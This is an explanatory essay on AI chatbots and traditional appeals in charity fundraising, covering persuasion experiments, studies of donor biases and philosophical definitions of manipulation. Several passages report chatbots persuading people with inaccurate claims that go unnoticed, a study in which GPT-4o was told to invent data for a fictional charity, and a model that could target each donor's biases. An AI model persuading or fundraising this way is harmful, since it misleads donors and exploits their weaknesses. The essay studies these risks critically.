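White and colleagues used a chatbot to move money toward a charity that evaluators recommend, while here chatbots kept money away from an evaluator. Such conversations seem able to push donations in whichever direction the operator chooses.

To find out what drives action, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models in the second petition experiment one of eight instructions. These included stirring up empathy and outrage, helping the person plan when and how to act, drawing out a series of small commitments, and making the person imagine regretting inaction. Two others told the model to provide either issue information, meaning facts and expert findings about the problem, or impact information, meaning evidence of what the person's own action would achieve. The last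 let the model mix all the other techniques freely.

Issue information was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The mixed strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitments at 20.6. Across the conditions of the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in opinions and −0.15 with the change in signing. The correlations were almost identical in the second experiment.

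For a charity, issue information might be the number of children who go hungry, while impact information would be what £1 buys for one of them. The difference probably matters most for people who already support the cause, who account for most of the effect on action. They know hunger is bad, but they may need a reason to think their pound will make a difference.

So the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they don't show that impact information is the best way to raise money. Impact information raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, behind three of the other strategies. Claude's conversations for Save the Children used it every time, so there is no second strategy to compare it with. The effects of the eight strategies on signatures also differed by only 7.5 points from best to worst. A reasonable guess is that Claude would have raised a good deal of money with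 most of them, and that getting someone into a real conversation and asking for the gift mattered more than the choice of strategy. Repeating the Save the Children experiment with the same model and several strategies would test this.

### Many claims, true and false

The experiments on British policy show in more detail why AI models persuade, at least for opinions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

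Speed explains much of the models' advantage over the debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI in two four-hour sessions. The researchers did not test a slowed model on donations.

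An AI that writes faster can fit more factual claims into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to find every checkable claim in a sample of conversations and check each one by searching the web. The models made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or from a different experiment. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups' opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

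This alone is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. There are only thirteen data points, and a persuader who makes many claims usually makes many accurate ones, so the two counts are correlated. A further analysis strengthens the evidence by showing that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

People also rarely noticed the errors. After each conversation, participants said whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

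Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Making more arguments may also raise the odds that one of them suits the listener. If so, a model that can make 37 points in a quarter of an hour has less need of a profile to tailor its arguments.

These findings concern opinions, and the relation between claims and persuasion may well be weaker for gifts. In the petition experiments, the strategy that fills a conversation with factual claims, issue information, was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to act. People's failure to notice errors seems more likely to carry over to giving. Donors can't check a statistic during a chat any more easily than voters can, and they may be less inclined to doubt one that comes from a charity. If a model gives a false figure,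 such as £1 paying for three meals when it pays for one, the charity will probably have to catch the mistake itself.

*The Bots of Persuasion* shows how easily a chatbot can be made to invent facts. The researchers had GPT-4o chatbots ask for money for a fictional wildlife charity and instructed them to make up realistic data and stories. The chatbots could therefore give any answer that sounded right.

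### Tactics and tone

In conversations between people, as in the petition experiments, results differed little between strategies. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* reanalyzed the 1,017 PersuasionForGood dialogues between online workers. Three language models separately labeled each of the persuaders' 10,600 messages, choosing from 41 strategies in 11 categories. Just over half of the dialogues ended in a gift. The categories of strategy persuaders used explained only about 1.5% of the variation in who gave.

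Among the individual strategies, guilt stood out because it was associated with less giving. Of the 104 dialogues in which a persuader tried to make the other person feel guilty, 32.7% ended in a gift, compared with 56.0% of the rest. Dialogues that used reciprocity, such as a promise to match the other person's donation, ended in a gift more often than those that didn't (72.2% compared with 52.2%).

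Nobody assigned these tactics at random, so the results don't show that fundraisers should drop guilt and offer to match gifts. Persuaders may turn to guilt when they feel that they are losing. Consistent with this, 45.9% of people gave when the guilt came early in the conversation and only 15.6% when it came late. Early guilt still did worse than no guilt, but the difference could be due to chance. With reciprocity, persuaders may offer to match a gift after the other person has already agreed to give. In the paper's example, the persuader says "That's great!" before promising to match the donation, which suggests that this happened.

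The labels are also rough. All three models assigned the same strategy to only 34% of messages, and all three found guilt in only 16 dialogues. But the gap between dialogues with and without guilt was about 23 points under each model's labels, so the pattern looks reliable, though its cause remains in doubt.

The other person's apparent interest predicted giving much better than the persuader's tactics did. Categories of strategy explained 1.5% of the variation in giving, and adding measures of the person's mood and interest raised this to 8.2%. Some of the people who sounded interested presumably favored the charity from the start, and others may have warmed to it as they talked, but the transcripts don't show which.

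*The Bots of Persuasion* tested a chatbot's manner instead of its tactics. The 360 participants, from the EU or the UK, were randomly assigned to spend three minutes with one of eight versions of the chatbot. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational.

The differences in giving between the eight versions were not statistically significant. Emotional chatbots, which told personal stories and expressed grief or joy, raised no more than rational ones, which quoted research and statistics. In a separate check, however, only 38% of people who talked to a pessimistic, submissive and rational chatbot recognized it as rational, probably because they took its pessimism for emotion. The experiment could therefore have missed a real difference between emotional and rational appeals.

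People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and thought it less competent, yet they gave slightly more. The difference in giving was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the chatbot's attitude explained only about 1% of the variation in gifts. Since the money was virtual, the result is a hint at best. If it holds up with real money, a charity that judged its chatbot by donations alone would pick a version that leaves people unhappier and less trusting, and they might give less the next time it asked.

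Across all eight versions, people who trusted the chatbot more also gave more. This fits poorly with the result for pessimism, so such correlations need careful interpretation. Someone who likes wildlife and has decided to give may well rate the chatbot favorably afterward, so trust could be a result of the decision as much as a cause.

Making a chatbot seem more human doesn't appear to help either. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), 76 people talked to a charity's chatbot with or without human touches, such as a name and a personal story. These touches made the chatbot seem more humanlike, but they also produced negative attitudes toward it and did not make people more willing to donate. People preferred a plain chatbot that used logical arguments. The experiment had about 19 people in each of four groups and did not measure actual gifts, so it could easily have missed a moderate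 effect in either direction.

None of the experiments on tone included a group that received no appeal, so they can only compare one chatbot with another. They still suggest that a charity has little to gain from refining its chatbot's personality and would learn more by checking the facts the chatbot gives.

### Paid attention

The main doubt about these large effects is whether donors would stay in the conversation without pay. Participants in the Save the Children experiment earned about £12 an hour. They could end the conversation after two exchanges, and half went on for five or more. This shows that they found the chat tolerable, but they had already set aside the time for the study.

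Most of a charity's donors will ignore a chat window. Uptake matters more for a conversation than for a written message because a message takes much less effort to read. In White and colleagues' experiment, the gain from a conversation was about 1.6 times the gain from a written message. If those figures held for a charity's own donors, the message would raise more money whenever more than 1.6 times as many people read it as took part in a conversation. For example, if 200 of every thousand donors read an email and 100 talked to a chatbot, the email would raise more, even though the chatbot is more persuasive per person reached.

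The people who choose to talk will also differ from the participants in these experiments. Most will already be supporters, who are easier to persuade to act, but many of them would have given without a conversation, so the chatbot could look either better or worse than it did in the laboratory. A charity that offers the chat to a random half of its visitors should count the gifts of everyone in both halves, including people who closed the chat window immediately.

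## The known biases that appeals draw on

Both letters and chats often rely on a few regular tendencies in how people give, which psychologists call biases. A photograph of one child, a suggested gift of $50 or the news that another donor gave $300 can each change what people give. Some of these features distort the reader's judgment, some supply a true and relevant fact, and some just make it unpleasant to refuse.

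These biases usually have small effects on giving. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies and more than two million people. On average, a fundraising technique had a correlation of 0.08 with giving (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.12). If gifts out of a £1 bonus have a standard deviation of 40p, that is about 6p more per person. Saeri and colleagues are not certain of this figure because the reviews had limitations.

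### One child and many

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes an experiment in which 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania each earned $5 for filling in a survey about technology. They received the money in $1 bills, with an envelope and a letter asking for a gift to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics, such as the 11 million Ethiopians who needed food. Others showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the statistics gave $1.17.

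Small and colleagues attribute this "identifiable victim effect" mainly to sympathy, which one child arouses and a statistic does not. Proportion may also matter, because a gift to Rokia seems to help everyone in need when she is the only person described, while the same gift seems to help only a tiny share of 11 million people.

Half of the participants first read a short lesson about the bias. The lesson made giving more consistent, but only by reducing gifts to Rokia, which averaged $1.36 in this group, while gifts in response to the statistics stayed low at $1.26. In another experiment, Rokia's story raised $2.38 on its own and $1.43 when the letter also gave the statistics.

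The effect has not held up well. The original experiment had only about 30 people in each group. Maier and colleagues repeated it in 2024 and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Whether the letter identified a victim explained about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original experiment, but at most 0.3% in the replication. An older meta-analysis of 41 studies found an effect, but the correlation was only 0.05, or about 4p on the scale above. The effect was reliable mainly in particular conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a child in poverty.

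*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* lists emphasizing individual beneficiaries among the techniques with the most robust evidence. A charity might reasonably expect a good photograph to help a little, but not to double its income.

A true story about one child informs readers, but it distorts their judgment if they assume the child is typical or misunderstand where their money goes. Rokia's letter said that any money would go to her, but the researchers gave it to Save the Children.

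A related bias is scope insensitivity, the tendency to value helping many people about as much as helping a few. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) describes surveys in which people would pay about as much for famine relief in Ethiopia as in all of Africa. One explanation is that people are paying for the satisfaction of having helped, which does not grow with the number helped.

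Economists dispute these results, partly because the surveys asked about imaginary payments. If the bias is real, it distorts the judgment of anyone who wants to do as much good as possible. Someone who gives for the satisfaction of helping is not making the same mistake, and may not be making one at all. A charity can counter the bias by stating what a gift achieves per person.

### Suggested amounts and defaults

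A default is what happens if the donor changes nothing, such as a monthly gift when the box for it is already ticked on a web page. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they never notice it. A suggested amount is weaker because the donor still has to choose it, but it gives people a number to start from.

Karlan and List tested suggested amounts in a mailing to past donors. Each reply card listed the person's highest previous gift, 1.25 times that gift and 1.5 times that gift. The letter used one of these amounts, chosen at random, as its example gift. The lowest example raised 91 cents per letter, the middle one $1.00 and the highest 98 cents, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The test was mild because every card showed all three amounts. Karlan and List also cite Mal Warwick's finding that lowering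 the amounts on the card typically brings in more money because more people respond.

Another common technique is to say that even a small gift helps. *Review what works to promote charitable donations*, an online discussion of the research, reports that more people then give but each gives less, so the total is about the same.

A suggested amount can give donors relevant information if the charity explains it, for example by saying that £10 pays for a week of school meals. Without an explanation, it shifts donors' judgment of what is appropriate without informing them. A pre-ticked box can even lead donors to give money they never decided to give.

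### What other donors gave

In *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, Shang and Croson (2009) worked with an American public radio station during its 2003 fund drives. Experimenters answered the phones as volunteers and told some callers, truthfully, that another member had given $75, $180 or $300 before asking how much they would like to pledge. Callers in the control group heard nothing about other members.

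Among the 538 callers with complete records, those who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, compared with $106.72 in the control group, a gain of 12%. After adjustment for factors such as the day and the caller's sex, the estimated gain ranges from about $11 to $40, depending on how the analysis treats a few very large pledges. The $75 figure had no effect, and the $180 figure had an inconsistent effect. Everyone who called had already decided to give, so the experiment tested only the effect on gift size.

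The $300 figure had a clear effect only on new members. Shang and Croson suggest that new members are less sure how much to give and so look to others for guidance. A year later, 32% of the new members who had heard the figure gave again, compared with 12% of those who had heard nothing. This suggests that donors did not resent the higher request. But the effect seems very large for one sentence heard a year earlier, and it comes from 328 people split among four groups.

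Murphy, Batmunkh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tried to replicate the experiment and found no effect. But most of their donors were renewing members, for whom Shang and Croson had also found no effect, so the replication provides little evidence about new donors. More broadly, *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (2025), a meta-analysis, notes that social norms affect giving in some cases but not in others.

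What others give is relevant to someone working out a fair share. But the station could have quoted many true figures. The $300 gift it quoted was larger than about 90% of gifts in the previous year's drives, and the median was $75. A caller who hears only about the $300 gift may think it is normal, so a true figure can still distort judgment when the charity picks it for its size.

Shang and Croson describe a similar choice in a fundraising campaign among Swiss students. Some students read that 64% of their fellow students had given in a recent semester, and others read that 46% had given over the past ten years. Both figures were accurate. In the first group, 77% gave, compared with 74.7% in the second. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for each student's past giving.

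### Matching gifts

In a matching campaign, a wealthy donor promises to add to what other people give. Karlan and List wrote to 50,083 past donors to a liberal American non-profit in August 2005. A third received the usual letter. The rest read that another member would add $1, $2 or $3 to every dollar they gave, up to a limit.

The match raised the response rate from 1.8% to 2.2%, or four more gifts per thousand letters. Revenue rose from 81 to 97 cents per letter, a 19% gain excluding the matching money. The average gift among donors did not increase.

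Larger matches did not reliably raise more money. The $1 match raised 94 cents per letter, the $2 match $1.03 and the $3 match 94 cents, and the differences could be due to chance. With a $3 match, the charity receives $4 for each dollar a donor gives, twice as much as with a $1 match. Donors who cared about the total might have given more because each dollar achieved more, or less because the match already supplied part of the money. The simplest explanation is that donors responded to the existence of a match and paid little attention to its size, as scope insensitivity would predict, and here they were giving real money.

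The gain also came almost entirely from states that George W. Bush had won in 2004. Revenue rose by 55% there and did not change in the other states. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) reports two more mailings, sent to nearly 20,000 past donors of a charity, which gave only weak evidence that matches work. Active supporters tended to respond well, but lapsed donors did not respond or gave less.

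A real match gives donors true and relevant information because it changes what a gift achieves. In Karlan and List's experiment, the matching donors had agreed to pay only in proportion to what others gave. If they had been willing to pay the full sum anyway, the offer would have misled people about the value of their own dollar. The reply card also added pressure by urging readers not to lose the match and to give that day.

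### The cost of saying no

Appeals to guilt and social pressure work by making it unpleasant to refuse, and they can do this without giving the donor any information about the charity. In the PersuasionForGood dialogues, guilt appeals were associated with fewer donations, perhaps because persuaders turned to them when they were already failing to persuade. Social pressure is harder to detect in donation figures, because a gift made to escape an awkward moment looks the same as one made gladly.

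In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) found a way to separate the two motives. In 2008, their fundraisers visited 7,668 homes in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for a well-liked local children's hospital, others for a little-known hazard research center in North Carolina.

Some households had no warning that a solicitor would visit. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group received the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and solicitors skipped the households that ticked it. If people enjoy giving, the flyer should make them more likely to be home, but if they give only because they dislike refusing, it should make them more likely to avoid the door.

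The table shows the results after adjustment for the solicitor, the place and the time of the visit.

| | Opened door (hospital) | Gave (hospital) | Opened door (research center) | Gave (research center) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flyer | 41.3% | 7.2% | 41.7% | 4.6% |
| Flyer | 37.3% | 7.0% | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Flyer with opt-out box | 30.7% | 5.2% | 32.8% | 2.7% |

On balance, people avoided the solicitors. The plain flyer did not change the share of people who gave, probably because some willing donors made sure to be home while some reluctant ones avoided the visit. The opt-out box cut that share by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the research center. Nearly all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less, the size people might give to end an awkward conversation. People who liked the charity but not the visit could have given by mail or online, but only one household did.

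The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on opening doors. Before adjustment, households whose flyer had an opt-out box gave to the hospital slightly more often than households without a flyer. The adjustment is reasonable because the researchers did not run every version on every day. But the fall in giving is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when the results for the two charities are combined.

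To estimate how people felt about the visits, DellaVigna and colleagues built a model of the choice at the door. In simplified form, a person who gives an amount g, up to $10, gets:

satisfaction = money kept + pleasure from giving g − S × ($10 − g)

The last term is the discomfort of giving less than $10 to someone's face. For the hospital, S, the discomfort per dollar short of $10, was about 0.375, so refusing caused discomfort equivalent to losing $3.75, and giving $4 still caused $2.25 worth. Each dollar given removes 37.5 cents of discomfort, so it feels like giving only 62.5 cents. Someone who does not care about the hospital would still lose by giving, so they refuse and bear the full $3.75 of discomfort. For someone who cares a little, the reduction in discomfort can be enough to turn a refusal into a gift, or a small gift into a bigger one.

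In the model, about three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were glad of the visit. The others would have preferred not to meet the solicitor and to give less or nothing.

A visit to raise money for the hospital left households worse off by an average of $1.10, counting those where nobody answered. It raised an average of 72 cents, or 24 cents after the solicitor's pay. To make up for the loss, the hospital would have had to do about $4.50 worth of good with each remaining dollar. A very effective charity might manage that, but few donors would expect their gift to have such a loss to offset.

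Most of the harm fell on people who gave nothing, so a charity that surveys only its donors would miss most of it. In the model, about 35% of households opened the door and refused. Their discomfort, valued at $3.75 each, comes to about $1.30 per household visited, which is more than the average loss across all households. Donors as a group therefore gained slightly, even though half of them would rather have avoided the visit. The research center did less harm, at 44 cents per household, because people found it easier to refuse a charity they cared less about.

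DellaVigna and colleagues recommend letting people opt out by ticking a box. In their model, the box halves the loss to households and slightly increases what the hospital raises after costs, partly because solicitors can skip the homes that ticked it. But across both charities, the box lowered actual donations by about 30 cents per household, a result on the border of statistical significance, so it may cost the charity money.

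The model also assumes that people know beforehand how they will feel. If someone who dreads a solicitor's visit ends up enjoying giving once the conversation starts, the model overstates the harm. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2012), DellaVigna and colleagues expect similar results for other high-pressure methods, such as telephone drives, but less so for mail.

A fundraising chatbot asks directly and waits for an answer, like a visitor, but no person is present, as with a letter. Refusing it might bother people very little, or it might feel much like refusing a person, especially if they don't know whether they are talking to one. A charity could test this by repeating the Chicago design. It would tell a random half of its donors that a chatbot was going to ask for money, offer them a button to decline, and measure how many pressed it and which gifts were lost.

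### Choosing a bias for each donor

A language model could appeal to a different bias in each donor at almost no extra cost. It could tell a new donor about another donor's $300 gift, offer to match an active supporter's donation, and send a photograph of one child to someone who has responded to such pictures before.

In the field experiments, new members seem to respond differently from renewing members, and active donors from lapsed ones, which gives some reason to think tailoring could work. But such differences do not always make it worthwhile. In Karlan and List's mailing, the match worked in some states and made no difference in others. Sending the match letter only where it worked, and the usual letter elsewhere, would have raised about a tenth of a cent more per letter than sending the match to everyone. The gain would be larger if matches put off lapsed donors, but a charity could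 use a spreadsheet to send those donors the usual letter.

There is almost no direct evidence that language models exploit individual donors' biases in fundraising. None of the experiments described so far had a model identify and use the bias each donor was most susceptible to, and then counted the resulting gifts. The closest examples are the petition experiments, where one instruction let the model mix techniques freely, and MERIT, which records what has worked on each simulated insurance customer.

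If a model did learn to choose this way, it would probably single out some of the people who find it hardest to refuse. Donation records would not reveal this, because a $10 gift looks the same whether the donor was glad to be asked or would have ticked the box.

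## What makes an appeal manipulative

To judge whether an appeal is manipulative, a charity needs a definition of manipulation and has to look at how the appeal works. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. In a 2026 debate in the Journal of Practical Ethics, Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who have each written a recent book on manipulation, criticize each other's theories.

Philosophers largely agree on examples of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a case in which Irving wants Tonya to do something and has run out of good arguments. He might exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, play on a fear or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation. They are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, which leaves a person no reasonable alternative. It is harder to say what they have in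 common and how they differ from harmless influences such as dressing well for an interview.

### Bypassing reason

One definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning altogether, fits hardly any real tactic. It does fit the contrast with rational persuasion, and imaginary cases such as a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink. But Tonya can think about her guilt or fear before she decides, and even a lie works through reasoning, because the victim draws a sensible conclusion from a false premise.

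A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, is too broad. It would include graphic pictures of what smoking does, which may give smokers no new information, and appeals to the Golden Rule, which rely on people imagining how someone else would feel. Few people would call either manipulative.

To address this problem, the philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's reasoning and try to make it go wrong, so that the person fails to respond properly to the reasons they have. This account explains well why lies are manipulative, but it doesn't specify which reasons count. That matters for charity, where a donor may have a moral reason to give and a financial reason not to.

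### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "hidden influence." On this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability. The influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Vulnerabilities include the biases most people share as well as one person's particular fears, hopes and circumstances.

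Their best argument starts from the feeling of having been manipulated. People usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them, but people who discover that they were manipulated realize they had not understood their own motives. This difference matters in practice, because a buyer who knows that a salesperson is flattering them can allow for it.

But some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another case, by Moti Gorin, a man openly tries to make a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic relapse, so that she will lose a promotion to him. He drinks in front of her and keeps offering her drinks.

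Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed, but that doesn't describe the man with the drinks. Klenk also finds it odd that, on their view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman did exactly what he does to everyone else. Susser and colleagues can still criticize the attempt, but whether it counts as manipulation depends on how alert the buyer was.

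### Faulty mental states and the person's interest

In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this kind of account the most influential but rejects it.

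The account fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and groundless jealousy. It also explains why an open guilt trip can be manipulative, since guilt can be excessive even when no one hides the effort to produce it. But philosophers disagree about whose standards apply. Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel very guilty, so he is not tricking her by his own standards, though he probably is by a more objective one.

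Nagging is harder to explain, because a child who asks for ice cream forty times gives the parents no false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that such pressure works only when people act against their own better judgment, so tricking people and wearing them down are both ways of getting them to make a mistake. Cohen doubts this, with some reason, since a tired parent might sensibly decide that giving in is worth it for some peace.

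Barnhill's definition resembles Noggle's but adds that the person falls short in ways "typically not in her self-interest", or probably not in her interest on this occasion. This helps to exclude harmless cases, such as a host who flatters a nervous guest into feeling more confident than the facts justify. The host has produced a faulty belief, but calling this manipulation would be odd.

But people can manipulate someone for that person's own good. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving plays on her emotions to stop her. She is better off, but he still seems to have manipulated her. The word "typically" lets Barnhill include some of these cases, since a tactic that helps Tonya in this case may do harm in most others.

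Charity creates a further difficulty because every gift costs the donor money. If the donor's interests are only financial, every successful appeal harms them. But if those interests include helping other people, a charity could trick a generous person into making an excellent gift without harming them.

### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described manipulation as a middle ground between persuasion and coercion in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This isn't persuasion, because the doctor hasn't given the patient a good reason to take the drug, and it isn't coercion, because the patient still had a choice.

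The account of manipulation as pressure easily explains nagging and emotional blackmail, but it doesn't cover every case, since Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Even that may be too strong. DellaVigna and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people find it uncomfortable to refuse a solicitor, yet it would be strange to call every polite request at the door manipulative. In Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's narrower version, the manipulator stops trying to convince the person in good faith and applies calculated pressure to get agreement. By that standard, a solicitor is manipulative if they fall silent and stare, following a script that uses silence to make refusing harder, but not if they simply ask for a gift.

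### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition concerns the manipulator's attitude. In slightly simplified form, M is manipulating S if:

(a) M uses some method to get S to do, think or feel something, and

(b) M does not care whether the method shows S any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A rough test is whether the persuader would have used the same method even if it gave the target no reasons at all. The definition covers both open and hidden tactics, and it does not depend on how alert the target is. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this disregard for whether a method gives reasons "indifference" instead of "carelessness", because manipulators often plan with great care.

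Klenk's definition has the awkward result that a charity can manipulate donors while giving them an excellent reason to donate. Suppose a charity tests ten messages and keeps the one that raises the most, which happens to be a clear, true account of what a gift achieves. The charity would have kept a misleading message if it had raised more, so by Klenk's definition it is manipulating its donors. Klenk can reply that manipulation in this sense is not always wrong, since parents often do it to small children, but that leaves open whether the charity should stop.

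Some philosophers think the search for a single definition is a mistake. Cohen argues that no one feature is essential, and that cases are more or less manipulative depending on how many features they share with the clearest examples, such as exploiting a vulnerability, lacking transparency or having effects the person does not want. Barnhill has suggested that, for practical purposes, identifying what prompted an accusation of manipulation and asking whether that is objectionable matters more than agreeing on a definition. Barnhill's suggestion is probably the most useful advice for a charity.

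### A definition for AI systems

A language model's intentions are hard to establish, if it has any. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, therefore define manipulation by what a model's output is likely to do. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and Susser is among them. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

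1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine people's control over their decisions or make their decision-making worse.

Rationally persuasive output also meets the first condition, but it works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence that they can understand. El-Sayed and colleagues consider arguments in unintelligible technical language to be manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

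The researchers also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in how an appeal influences someone, regardless of the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. A donor who gives £10 to an excellent charity because of an invented deadline suffers process harm but perhaps no outcome harm, while the reverse is true of someone who gives away the rent money after reading accurate evidence. Outcome harm can also fall on other people, such as when an appeal draws money away from a charity that would have used it better.

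Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, built Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 3 Pro model on this work. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, but causes outcome harm only if it changes what someone believes or does in a way that is bad for that person. On this view, for which they cite Barnhill, the person's interest helps to measure the harm but no longer helps to define manipulation. This fits the case of Irving and Tonya, where he causes process harm by manipulating her but the outcome is good.

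Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one accepts. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss likewise notes that manipulators usually leave the choice to their target.

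A donor who believes in a false deadline still chooses whether to give, but false information makes it harder for people to achieve what they want, which is a harm on most views of autonomy. The claim that an appeal harms the donor's decision-making process is therefore easier to defend when the appeal misinforms people than when it only stirs their feelings.

The definition also depends heavily on two words that El-Sayed and colleagues leave undefined. They do not say when using a mental shortcut becomes "exploiting" it, or how much worse a decision must get before an appeal "degrades" it. Following other people, for example, is a shortcut, but often a sensible one for someone who knows little about a charity.

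### Six appeals

The definitions are easier to compare on particular appeals. Suppose a real charity that spends its money well does each of the following:

- **Cost per life:** It sends a true estimate of what it costs to save a life to a donor who likes numbers.
- **Photograph:** It sends a picture of one child to a donor who is known to respond to pictures.
- **Pre-ticked box:** Its donation page has a monthly gift already selected.
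- **Bereavement:** Its software infers that a donor's relative has just died, and it writes that week because it expects grieving people to give more.
- **False deadline:** It tells donors that a matching offer ends at midnight, when the offer has no deadline.
- **Similar donors:** It tells a donor, truthfully, what similar donors gave.

The table shows whether each appeal is manipulative under each definition. The philosophers have not assessed these appeals, so the classifications are inferences from their definitions. The first column takes "bypassing reason" literally, and the last uses the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues.

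| | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state | Hidden influence | Indifference | Against interest | Pressure | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per life | No | No | No | Depends | No | No | No |
| Photograph | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Depends |
| Pre-ticked box | If unnoticed | If unnoticed | If unnoticed | Yes | If unnoticed | No | Disputed |
| Bereavement | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Unclear |
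| False deadline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar donors | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |

The cost-per-life figure is the appeal least likely to be manipulative. It gives the donor a good reason to give, and liking numbers is not a weakness. Only Klenk's definition raises a doubt, because the charity might have been willing to send any message that worked. The charity should still say how uncertain the estimate is, or the donor may mistake a rough average for a guarantee.

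The false deadline is manipulative by every definition except the one that requires literally bypassing the donor's reasoning. That definition excludes it because the donor reasons well from a false premise, and this exclusion is a good reason to reject the definition. The hidden-influence account has the odd result that the same email manipulates donors who believe its fake countdown but not those who recognize it as fake.

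On most accounts, whether a pre-ticked box for monthly giving is manipulative depends on whether the donor notices it. A donor who misses it never decides to give monthly and believes they made a single gift. A donor who sees it and leaves it ticked because a monthly gift suits them has little to complain about. For Klenk, the box is manipulative in both cases if the charity ticked it only to raise more money, because a ticked box gives donors no reason to give monthly.

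Researchers who use the process-based definition differ about defaults. El-Sayed and colleagues list defaults among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, alongside anchoring and selective use of facts. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging, which changes how a choice is laid out, as distinct from manipulation. A developer who follows this narrower view of manipulation could test everything a fundraising chatbot says and still overlook a pre-ticked box beneath the chat.

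The bereavement appeal best shows how the definitions differ. The letter may be true, grief is a fitting response to a death, and some people want to give in a relative's memory, so someone who reads only the letter will find nothing wrong with it. The problem is the timing, which is hidden from the donor and isn't a reason to give. Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative. They use a very similar example, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people thought to have depression at the times of day when they feel worst.

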